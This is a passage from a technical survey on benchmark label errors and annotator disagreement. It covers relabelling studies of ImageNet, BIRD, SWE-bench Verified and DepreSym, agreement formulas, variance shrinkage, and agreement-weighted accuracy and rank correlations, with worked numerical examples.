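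Benchmarks built from questions that models fail can also collect contested items. In VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, the reference answer is the most common of ten human answers. Fewer than half of the annotators gave that answer on 19% of the questions Guo sampled, but on 66% of those that six models all failed. Agreement weights would discount most of a benchmark built from such failures. Careful curation may prevent this. AdVQA includes questions that fooled models but excludes those that annotators judged invalid, and only 10.5% of its answers are disputed.

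A simple count of failures treats all models as equally reliable. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimates the ability of each model together with the properties of each item. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters per item, in which model $m$ matches the label of item $i$ with probability

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

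Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty, $a_i$ how sharply the item separates weak from strong models, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Very weak models match the label with probability $c_i$ and very strong ones with probability $d_i$. $d_i$ is close to 1 on a sound item, but on a mislabelled one, models match the label less often as they get better. Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities from items where stronger models generally matched the label more often. They then fitted each item twice, with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second fit was.

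The second fit was better for 874 of 19,164 items. The language model GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, not counting matters of taste, the hit rate was the 95% reported earlier. Simply counting how many of the ten best models contradicted the label did nearly as well, with a hit rate of 91.5%. The method needs a large panel of models. With 7 models instead of 114, the hit rate among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%.

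Land and Bikel found three kinds of fault: mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and items with no single best answer, for example because two options are duplicates or two responses are about equally good. New labels cannot repair this third kind, so an auditor has to drop the items, accept several answers or give them less weight.

The hit rates may be too high, because GPT-5.4 reached its verdicts by weighing the arguments of other strong models. If those models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may count a correct label as an error. Land and Bikel saw signs of such false alarms on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, where the method flagged 6 of 165 items. On these items, weak models guessed almost at random, while strong models settled on the same plausible wrong answer. The method can also miss errors. If every model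 agrees with a wrong label, their answers contain no sign of the error, and only checking a random sample of labels can reveal it.

### Image classification

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided the problem of flags by relabelling all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed more than one class and 3.8% showed none. They then rescored ten models on the images with at least one valid class, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any class the annotators had found.

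| Model | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 1 | 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 2 | 2 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.87 | 87.86 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | 9 | 9 |
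| Gemma 4 | 69.48 | 74.87 | 10 | 10 |

Two models swap ranks only if correcting the labels raises the lower model's score more than the higher one's, by a margin larger than the original gap between them. This is why the scores moved more than the ranks. The three general-purpose language models at the bottom gained 5 to 6 points but kept their ranks because they had trailed the others by at least 12. Only 4 of the 45 pairs of models reversed order (tau = 0.82), and all 4 were among the 11 pairs that had been within 1.7 points of each other.

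Every reversal put a SigLIP model, trained on images with captions, above a model whose classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels and had probably learned some of their mistakes. On 2,763 images that showed a single class but carried the wrong label, the four models trained on ImageNet labels found the right class about 36% of the time, compared with about 43% for the SigLIP models and 46% for the language models. The original labels had counted all of these correct answers as wrong. Part of the difference may come from the relabelling itself, since the annotators could see suggestions from a model of the same type as SigLIP and, in a later round of checks, from language models.

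A corrected ranking also depends on who made the corrections. Guo compared the new labels with ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. But of the 9,858 original labels that are wrong according to at least one relabelling, only 3,008 are wrong according to both.

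About a third of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong, so correcting them could change the rankings much more. Guo's results for 103 models are below.

| Images | Answers accepted | Best model's accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,464 from ImageNet | Original and new | 62.5% → 70.5% | 0.95 |
| 4,767 of these that show an ImageNet class | New only | 64.3% → 65.3% | 0.93 |
| All 10,980 | Original and new | 42.2% → 55.5% | 0.90 |

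A tau of 0.90 means that about 5% of model pairs changed places. Models in the top ten moved by at most one place on the full benchmark and by at most two when only the new labels counted. Most images from outside ImageNet had no new human labels, so Guo used answers on which two language models agreed. When checked against one annotator's labels, the language models found only about two thirds of the errors. The middle row shows why an audit should report both numbers. The best model's score hardly moved, yet more pairs changed places than in the first row, where the best model's score rose by 8 points.

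Tau depends on the models as well as the labels. Guo's 103 classifiers range from AlexNet (2012) to recent systems, so most pairs are too far apart to swap places. With the same labels, a leaderboard of ten strong models could have a much lower tau.

Rankings are less stable when most of the labels are wrong. Guo selected ImageNet images for which many of 66 classifiers failed to predict the original label, then identified those where both relabellings confirmed that label and a single class. Guo ranked 36 other models on the full selection and on the confirmed images alone. For images that at least 40 classifiers failed, 38% of the labels were wrong and the tau between the two rankings was 0.89. For images that all 66 failed, 61% were wrong, tau was 0.72 and one model moved 13 places. Only 41 confirmed images remained in this second group, so chance accounts for some of the movement.

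Correcting labels can change other conclusions even when the ranking stays stable. Guo also compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. With the original labels, 22 models trained on images and captions fell short of the prediction by 3.7 points on average, but with the corrected labels they exceeded it by 2.1. This reversal depends partly on the language models' corrections, because on the ImageNet half, with human labels only, the shortfall just shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

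### Text-to-SQL and coding agents

The top systems on BIRD are only 1 to 3 points apart, so an error rate of 37% could easily matter. Zhou and colleagues did not rescore them on corrected queries, but calculated how large the effect could be. Correcting one reference query changes the gap between two systems by at most two items, when one system gains credit and the other loses it. If the estimated 564 errors all had this maximum effect, independently and in random directions, the standard deviation of the gap would be

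$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A system would then need a lead of 1.645 times that, or 5.1 points, for 95% confidence, and the first-ranked system led none of the next 20 by that much. Most corrections would have a smaller effect, so the calculation exaggerates random error. But it omits systematic error, which could favour one system by more than 5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also report a tau of 0.664 between the rankings of 30 systems on BIRD's development set and its hidden test set. The two sets contain different questions, so this tau doesn't measure the effect of correcting labels. Nobody outside the BIRD team knows how accurate the hidden labels are. Zhou and colleagues' noise model predicts a tau of only 0.41 if the hidden labels are clean. The reported tau could be higher because the two sets share the same kinds of error, or because the model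 overestimates the noise, which is plausible given its assumptions.

More direct evidence comes from Jin and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Zhou and colleagues. Jin's team found errors in 52.8% of the items in a smaller version of BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark. Correcting them moved systems by up to nine places in the rankings. The rates depend heavily on what counts as an error, and published estimates for text-to-SQL benchmarks run from 7% to over 50%. In the random sample that Zhou and colleagues checked, most errors were plain mistakes, such as a query that returns one account when several fit the question. Others were ambiguities, such as whether a school district's "average score" refers to a single school or to the mean across all its schools. Expert review can also miss errors. Of the 68 errors in that sample, 47 remained after the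 BIRD team revised the benchmark in November 2025.

The largest reordering comes from a benchmark without human labels. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a coding agent is counted as solving a task if its code passes the project's tests. One task required agents to convert a database password to text. The tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 faulty solutions passed. Annotators don't vote on solutions, so the benchmark can't be weighted by agreement, but the case shows how better marking changes a ranking.

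Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write stricter tests and ran them on 30 agents' 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. They inspected the results by hand and repaired the new tests for 53 tasks where these required details of the reference solution. The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the runner-up took the lead even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. All 30 agents changed position. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, which typically corresponds to a tau of a little over 0.6.

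The agents had originally solved 73.6% of the tasks on average, only 5 points less than the leader. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. An equal drop for every agent would have kept the order intact, but the drops among the top five ranged from 12.0 to 16.6 points, and those agents had been within 2.4 points of each other. Yu and colleagues retested only solutions that had already passed, so agents got no credit for correct solutions that the original tests had wrongly rejected.

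### Changing the annotators

Different annotators would produce somewhat different labels even if there were no errors to correct. *DepreSym* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 37 search systems that had ranked sentences from Reddit by their relevance to 21 symptoms of depression. A psychologist, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher each judged 21,580 of the sentences. Agreement was moderate, with pairwise kappas between 0.58 and 0.65. The official labels count a sentence as relevant only if all three annotators judged it relevant, which left 2,471 relevant sentences. A majority vote would have given 4,531, so about 2,000 sentences that two of the three annotators judged relevant count fully as irrelevant.

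Pérez and colleagues ranked the systems again using the labels of one annotator at a time.

| Source of the labels | Kendall's tau with the official ranking | Tau with more weight on the top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Doctoral student | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The doctoral student's tau of 0.94 means that about 20 of the 666 pairs of systems changed places. So annotators can disagree on many individual items and still rank the systems almost identically, provided that their disagreements don't favour particular systems. The second measure, which gives more weight to swaps near the top, is lower in every row, so the best systems changed places more than the overall tau suggests. This matters when the goal is to choose the best system.

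The human annotators have an advantage in these figures because each helped produce the official labels. GPT-4 did not, and it also marked far more sentences as relevant (7,051). The gap between 0.94 and 0.86 therefore doesn't measure how much worse GPT-4 is as an annotator. A fairer test would compare each source with labels from people who had no part in either ranking.

Stability on one benchmark does not carry over to others. In Jha's study of MultiPref, two rankings of six models disagreed on 4 of 15 pairs under one tie-breaking rule. The simulated relabellings of XL-SafetyBench left its ranking almost unchanged, but they tested only random error. Pérez and colleagues used human annotators with their own habits of judgement, so their results also include some systematic differences. But all three annotators followed the same guidelines, and they met to resolve ambiguities after labelling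 the first three symptoms. If the guidelines favoured certain systems, all four rankings would share that bias.

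## Turning agreement on each item into a weight

Agreement weighting needs only the separate judgements that a benchmark's builders originally collected, whereas correcting the benchmark means paying people to label it again. The weighting starts with a formula for agreement on each item, and different formulas can give the same item very different weights.

### Formulas for categories

Suppose $m$ annotators label an item and $n_c$ of them choose class $c$. The most direct measure is the share of annotator pairs that agree,

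$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

James gives this as a step towards Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, which averages $A$ over the whole dataset. A second measure, the majority margin, is the number of votes for the most popular class minus the number for the runner-up, divided by $m$. A third uses entropy, which is zero when one class gets every vote and highest when all $K$ classes get equally many. With $p_c = n_c/m$, one minus the normalised entropy is

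$$1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

| Votes of five annotators | Classes offered | Pairs that agree | Majority margin | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 3–2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3–2–0 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 3–1–1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The choice of formula determines how much weight contested items keep, and some formulas can nearly remove them. Suppose a two-class benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 600 are unanimous, 250 are split 4–1 and 150 are split 3–2. The 3–2 items make up 15% of the benchmark, but they keep 7.4% of the total weight if the weight is the share of agreeing pairs, 3.8% with the majority margin and only 0.6% with entropy.

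With three classes, the choice of formula can change which of two items counts as more contested. The caption about the woman with an umbrella split its annotators 3–1–1, which is a clearer result than 3–2–0 by the majority margin but a less clear one by the other two measures. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compares entropy with a simpler measure, the share of annotators outside the majority, and criticizes the simpler measure for ignoring how the minority voted. That share is 0.40 for both splits. But the entropy weight depends on how many classes a benchmark offers. Adding a third class that nobody chooses raises the weight of a 3–2 item from 0.03 to 0.39, because $\log K$ is larger.

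### Formulas for ratings

On a rating scale, the size of a disagreement matters too. If three annotators rate an item 4 and two rate it 3, 40% of the ten pairs of annotators agree, and the figure is the same if the two rate it 0. In *SHOE*, Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) had people rate the similarity of two human actions from 0 to 4. They gave partial credit for close ratings by scoring the agreement of two ratings as 1 minus a quarter of their difference. With this score, the average over all ten pairs is 0.85 if the two annotators rate the item 3 and 0.40 if they rate it 0.

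A more common choice starts from the standard deviation $s$ of an item's ratings:

$$w = 1 - \frac{s}{s_{\max}}.$$

The largest possible standard deviation, $s_{\max}$, is half the length of the scale, or 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. It occurs when half the annotators choose each end. (If the formula for $s$ divides by $m-1$ instead of $m$, $s_{\max}$ needs the matching factor $\sqrt{m/(m-1)}$.)

*An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews related measures that use the variance instead of the standard deviation. One minus the variance over its maximum gives higher weights, so a standard deviation of 1.0 on a five-point scale gives 0.75 instead of 0.50. The best-known index replaces that maximum with the variance of uniformly random ratings, which is 2 on the same scale. This index turns negative when annotators split between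 the two ends of the scale, so it would need a floor of zero to serve as a weight.

Inverse variance, $1/s^2$, has a stronger theoretical basis because it gives the most precise weighted average when measurements have independent errors and known variances. But annotators often all give an item the same number, which makes $s^2$ zero and the weight infinite. The made-up example of four items and five annotators from the beginning shows this problem.

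| Item | Ratings | $1 - s/s_{\max}$ | Variance $s^2$ | $1/s^2$ | Shrunken variance | Its inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 2.53 | 0.40 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.53 | 1.90 |

With raw inverse variance, only items A and D count. B and C have no effect, even though four of B's five annotators gave the same rating. Five identical ratings also don't prove that a sixth annotator would agree.

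Geneticists had the same difficulty when they measured thousands of genes with only a few repeats each. *On F-Modelling based Empirical Bayes Estimation of Variances* (2018) warns that extremely small or large sample variances produce misleading results. The usual repair is to shrink each variance towards the average. *Laplace Approximated EM Microarray Analysis* (2011) describes estimates that are weighted averages of a gene's own variance and the pooled variance of all genes, which is much better known because it rests on far more measurements. For a benchmark, this becomes

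$$\tilde{s}_i^2 = \frac{d\,\bar{s}^2 + (m-1)\,s_i^2}{d + m - 1},$$

where $\bar{s}^2$ is the average variance across items and $d$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. The table uses $d = 4$, which gives an item's own variance and the average equal say. The unanimous items now get 1.2 times the weight of B and 4.8 times that of C.

The right size for $d$ depends on how much the items' true variances differ. If every item had the same true variance and the ratings were normally distributed, the sample variances would still have a standard deviation of 71% of their average with five annotators and 20% with fifty. If the observed variances vary hardly more than that, $d$ should be large and the weights nearly equal. One way to choose $d$ is to hold out a few annotators and use the value that best predicts how much their ratings vary on each item.

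Shrinkage also works for categorical labels. In a dataset where 80% of annotator pairs agree on average, weighting an item's own agreement and the dataset average equally moves a unanimous item from 1.00 to 0.90 and an item with a 3–2 split from 0.40 to 0.60.

### Too few annotators

Suppose that 70% of the annotator population would give an item one label and 30% would give it the other. The probability that three randomly drawn annotators all agree is $0.7^3 + 0.3^3$, or 37%, and with five annotators it is still 17%. So an item that divides the population often gets the same full weight as an undisputed one.

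Five annotators split 5–0 on this item 17% of the time, 4–1 39% of the time and 3–2 44% of the time, counting majorities for either label. Its entropy weight is therefore 1.00, 0.28 or 0.03, depending on who labels it. The weight for the true 70–30 split would be 0.12, but the average over possible panels is 0.29, because a few votes tend to be more uniform than the population they come from. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias in entropy estimates. The share of agreeing pairs is unbiased, since its average over all possible panels, 0.58, equals the probability that two people from the population agree. It also varies less from panel to panel, between 0.40 and 1.00.

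Chance can even create all the variation in the weights. In one of the two hypothetical datasets with a kappa of 0.6, any two annotators had an 80% chance of agreeing on each item. If five annotators label each item in that dataset, about 55% of the items will get unanimous labels, 35% will split 4–1 and 10% will split 3–2. Entropy weights would then count some items more than 30 times as much as others, although all the items are equally contested. Such weights make the ranking less precise without any benefit. A simple check is to divide the annotators randomly into two halves, compute per-item agreement in each half and correlate the results across items. A correlation near zero means the weights are mostly noise.

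Two studies suggest that reliable estimates need about 20 annotators per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models to predict how annotators' votes divide on a three-class inference task, using up to 100 annotators per item. Training on three annotators' votes per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in matching the overall distribution, but only 51% of the improvement in tracking entropy from item to item, which rose to 89% with 20 annotators. Matching the distribution takes fewer votes because it depends mainly on the majority class's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured polarisation, the tendency of annotators to form opposing camps, and found that the error of its estimates fell little beyond 20 annotators.

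Few benchmarks have that many annotators per item. SimLex-999 does, but random error hardly affects its model ranking. With three to five annotators, there is more error to reduce, but the weights are poor. Shrinkage and a gentle formula, such as the share of annotator pairs that agree, reduce this problem.

### The ends of the scale

Agreement on a rating also depends on where the item lies on the scale. If the mean rating on a 1–5 scale is $M$, the variance cannot exceed $(M-1)(5-M)$. The standard deviation can therefore reach 2.0 at a mean of 3 but only 0.87 at a mean of 1.2, and reaching 0.87 would require one annotator in twenty to choose 5 and all the others 1. Weighting by standard deviation or variance gives more weight to items near the ends of the scale for this reason alone.

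In *A Semantics-Based Measure of Emoji Similarity*, Wijeratne, Balasuriya and colleagues (2017) asked ten annotators to rate from 0 to 4 whether one emoji could replace another. The ratings varied less towards either end of the scale, and for 153 of the 508 pairs, all ten annotators gave a 0. Weighting by raw inverse variance would give those 153 pairs infinite weight, even though the ratings do not distinguish between them. Noack and colleagues also found strong agreement on items where the most common rating was 0 or 4, and more varied ratings on the items in between.

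Giving extra weight to items near the ends of the rating scale widens the spread of the reference ratings, which can raise every model's correlation with them. Suppose a third of the items have a true rating $T$ of 1.2, a third 3.0 and a third 4.8. If the annotators' variance follows the binomial formula $(T-1)(5-T)/4$, it is 0.19 for the end items and 1.0 for the middle ones. Inverse-variance weights then count each end item 5.3 times as much as a middle one, which raises the variance of the true ratings from 2.16 to 2.96. Three models predict these ratings with random errors of different sizes.

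| Model | Error variance at the ends | Error variance in the middle | Unweighted correlation | Weighted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

All three correlations rise even though the models' predictions haven't changed, so a higher weighted correlation doesn't show that weighting has removed noise. C also overtakes A, because C does better at the ends of the rating scale, where the weights are now concentrated.

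One way to adjust for the mean is to compare each item's variance with the largest variance possible at its own mean, on a scale from $L$ to $H$:

$$w = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(M-L)(H-M)}.$$

The denominator again needs the factor $m/(m-1)$ if $s^2$ divides by $m-1$. A variance of 0.25 now gives a weight of 0.94 at a mean of 3 but 0.67 at a mean of 1.2. O'Neill describes an index by Brown and Hauenstein that is the same except that it runs from −1 to 1. The maximum in the denominator assumes that at least one annotator chose each end of the scale. With five annotators on a 1–5 scale, items with means below 1.8 or above 4.2 can't meet this assumption, and these are the items that most need the adjustment. If all the annotators choose the same end, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

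Another approach compares an item's variance with what is typical at its mean. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) uses the hypothesis that the variance is a constant share $a$ of the maximum, and gives a least-squares formula for $a$. On a 1–5 scale, with $v_i = (M_i-1)(5-M_i)$,

$$a = \frac{\sum_i v_i s_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Dividing $s_i^2$ by $a v_i$ gives a ratio that is above 1 when annotators disagree about an item more than is usual for its position on the scale. We can shrink these ratios towards 1 and then invert them to get weights. The ratio is undefined for a unanimous item at an endpoint of the scale, so 1 is a sensible default.

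Pieper and Voran (2026), in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, fitted this curve to 16 datasets of speech, image and video ratings and found shares from 0.145 to 0.255. They point out that a share below 0.25 predicts impossibly small variances at some means. To average 1.2, for example, whole-number ratings need a variance of at least 0.16, but a share of 0.145 predicts 0.11. They propose a curve that is flatter in the middle of the scale:

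$$(M-1)(5-M)\big(w_0 + w_1(M-3)^2\big),$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are constants fitted to the data.

In one of their speech datasets, all the votes for 28% of the recordings fell on two neighbouring numbers, which gives the smallest variance possible at a given mean. For those recordings, the mean determines the variance, so an unadjusted weight mostly reflects where the mean lies between two whole numbers. Two recordings with means of 3.0 and 3.5 would get different weights even if the annotators had agreed as closely as the scale allowed on both.

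Mean ratings near the ends of the scale are more precise, so the adjustment loses some of the precision that inverse-variance weights are meant to gain, but it keeps the mix of easy and difficult distinctions closer to what the benchmark's builders chose. A simpler compromise is to sort the items into bands by mean rating and rescale the weights so that each band keeps its original share of the total. Agreement then affects only how much an item counts relative to others in the same band.

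### Model uncertainty as a substitute

Many benchmarks have only one label per item, or publish only the majority label. A language model can assign a probability to every possible answer, and its uncertainty could stand in for the missing disagreement, but only if that uncertainty reflected the item more than the particular model.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested whether six models are uncertain about the same items. They used 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how evenly each model spread probability over the answers it had not chosen. Averaged over all 15 pairs of models, the rank correlation of this measure across items was between −0.010 and 0.087, depending on the benchmark. For the three smallest models, it was slightly higher, between 0.028 and 0.177. Weights based on one model's uncertainty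 would therefore be almost uncorrelated with weights based on another's.

The measure leaves out how confident the model was in its chosen answer, and full entropy might correlate better between models. The models were also fairly small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one model's uncertainty as a property of the item.

A more direct test compares a model's uncertainty with human disagreement. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to judge chatbot answers. They correlated the standard deviation of each judge's probability distribution over the possible scores with the standard deviation of the human judgements. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.27 across judges and prompts. On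 HelpSteer2, where annotators rate single answers, GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but was about zero for complexity and verbosity.

These figures probably understate the relationship, because the MT-Bench comparisons had fewer than three human judgements each on average. That made the human standard deviations very noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. Even so, a judge's spread is a weak predictor of which individual items people would dispute. The spread also depends on the prompt. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before scoring MT-Bench answers one at a time, the average spread fell by about two thirds.

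Weighting may also inflate the score of the model that supplies the weights, if that model is in the ranking. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so the weights favour the items that this model gets right. Suppose two models each answer 75% of the items correctly. Model A is confident on half of the items, and gets 90% of those and 60% of the rest right, while model B gets 75% of each half right. If the items on which A is unsure count a quarter as much as the others, A scores 84% and B still scores 75%.

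## Putting the weights into a rank correlation or an accuracy score

The simplest way to use agreement weights is to replace the plain count of correct answers with a weighted one:

$$\text{accuracy}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the agreement weight of item $i$, from one of the formulas in the last section. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them changes nothing. As with plain accuracy, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can affect their order.

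Suppose we weight each of the 1,000 two-class items in the last section's benchmark by the share of annotator pairs that agree on it, and two models answer as follows.

| Votes | Items | Weight | Correct answers, model A | Correct answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 1.0 | 540 | 528 |
| 4–1 | 250 | 0.6 | 175 | 180 |
| 3–2 | 150 | 0.4 | 75 | 90 |

Model B leads model A by 79.8% to 79.0% on plain accuracy. On weighted accuracy, A leads by 83.3% to 83.0%, because it scores 675 out of a total weight of 810 and B scores 672. B led on plain accuracy only because of the items on which annotators disagreed.

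Unequal weights make a score rest on fewer items. The effective number of items,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is the count of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, if every item were equally noisy. It is 919 for the weights in the table and about 730 for entropy weights, which would widen the margin of error by 4% and 17%. If the items with low weights really are noisier, the loss is smaller and can turn into a gain.

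Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, use the same effective number in machine translation. They reweight translation systems to control how much errors of meaning matter relative to clumsy wording. They choose the set of weights with the highest effective number among the many that achieve a given balance. They also report that number as a share of the original number of systems, which would be just as informative beside an agreement-weighted score.

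### Weighted Spearman correlation

For ratings, rank the items as usual, then use weights in the means, variances and covariance of the ranks:

$$\bar{R}_X = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_{X,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \operatorname{cov}_w(R_X,R_Y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_{X,i}-\bar{R}_X)(R_{Y,i}-\bar{R}_Y)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

$$r_{s,w} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}_w(R_X,R_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{cov}_w(R_X,R_X)\,\operatorname{cov}_w(R_Y,R_Y)}}.$$

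A made-up example with six items, two of them contested, shows how this can reverse a ranking.

| Item | Weight | Human rank | Model A's rank | Model B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Model A ranks the four items with high agreement perfectly but swaps the two contested ones. Model B ranks the contested items correctly but misplaces each of the other four by two ranks. Without weights, B has the higher rank correlation, 0.543 to A's 0.486.

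With weights, the total weight is 4.4 and all three weighted mean ranks are 15.4/4.4 = 3.5. The weighted sum of squared deviations from that mean is 13.9 for the humans and for each model. The weighted sum of products with the human deviations is 12.1 for A and 5.9 for B, and the total weight cancels, so

$$r_{s,w}(A) = \frac{12.1}{13.9} = 0.871, \qquad r_{s,w}(B) = \frac{5.9}{13.9} = 0.424.$$

A now leads by a wide margin. The effective number of items falls from 6 to 4.4²/4.08 = 4.75.

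The example shows that weighting can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show that the new order is right. If annotators split on items 2 and 5 because those items are difficult, B's success on them may be the best evidence of its ability. Choosing between the two orders requires outside evidence, which the next section covers. Even mild down-weighting reverses the ranking, since A overtakes B as soon as the weight of the two contested items drops below 0.89. The unweighted Kendall's tau is already higher for A (0.33) than for B (0.20), so the choice of coefficient can matter as much as the weights.

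This version weights the items but leaves their ranks alone, so a contested item still takes up a full place in the order. If a model puts one such item far too high, every item that it jumps over shifts by one rank, and those shifts count at full weight. To avoid this, we can weight the ranks themselves. Without ties, the weighted rank of an item is the total weight of the items below it plus half its own weight:

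$$R_i = \sum_{j:\,x_j < x_i} w_j + \frac{w_i}{2}.$$

An item with weight 2 then has the same effect as two copies of an item with weight 1, and an item with weight 0 has no effect. In the example, weighted ranks give 0.857 for A and 0.574 for B, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks by more than a third.

The two versions differ most when weights are very low. If items 2 and 5 had zero weight, model B would score 0.38 with ordinary ranks and 0.60 with weighted ones. Deleting the two items before ranking the rest would also give B a score of 0.60, so weighted ranks are the better choice if a low weight is meant as a partial deletion. Leaderboard maintainers should state which version they use, since the same weights can produce quite different scores.

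### Weighting pairs of items

Shayegh and Kazemi prove that if the weights add up to 1, a weighted variance equals the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between the two values times the product of their weights. The same algebra works for the covariance:

$$\operatorname{cov}_w(R_X,R_Y) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,(R_{X,i}-R_{X,j})(R_{Y,i}-R_{Y,j}).$$

A weighted Spearman correlation weights each pair of items by the product of their individual weights. Kendall's tau can use the same pair weights, and is then the total weight of the pairs in the right order minus the total weight of those in the wrong order, divided by the total weight of all pairs. In the six-item example, the weighted tau is 0.78 for A and 0.27 for B.

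The product of two items' weights can be a poor measure of how certain their order is. In the four-item example from the beginning, all five annotators gave item A a 1, while item C got 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. With weights based on the standard deviation, the pair A–C gets a weight of only 0.11 because the annotators disagreed about C. But none of them rated A above C, so the order of that pair is fairly clear. The pair B–C gets almost the same weight (0.09), even though two annotators rated B higher, two rated C higher and, if the ratings are listed in the same order for both items, one rated them equal.

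Measuring agreement on the pair itself is more direct. Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation*, proposed this for word similarity. They objected that Spearman's correlation with mean ratings gives every item the same weight. Suppose annotators rank words by their similarity to "singer", and 90% put "performer" above "person" but only 51% put "musician" above "performer". A model that reverses the first order makes a far more serious mistake than one that reverses the second, which is hardly a mistake.

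Avraham and Goldberg asked annotators to rank a few candidate words by their similarity to a target word. For each two candidates, $R$ is the share of annotators who ranked the first above the second. The comparison gets a weight of $|2R-1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. If $\delta$ is 1 when the model prefers the first word and −1 otherwise, then $s = \delta(2R-1)$ is positive when the model sides with the majority, and the model's score is

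$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \max(s, 0)}{\sum |s|}.$$

Their own illustration, for the word "singer", includes three comparisons that rest on annotators' rankings.

| First word | Second word | $R$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | musician | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| artist | person | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| musician | performer | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On these three comparisons, a model that gets only the last one wrong scores (0.8 + 0.6)/1.6 = 0.875. A model that gets only the first one wrong scores (0.6 + 0.2)/1.6 = 0.5. Without weights, both would score 0.67.

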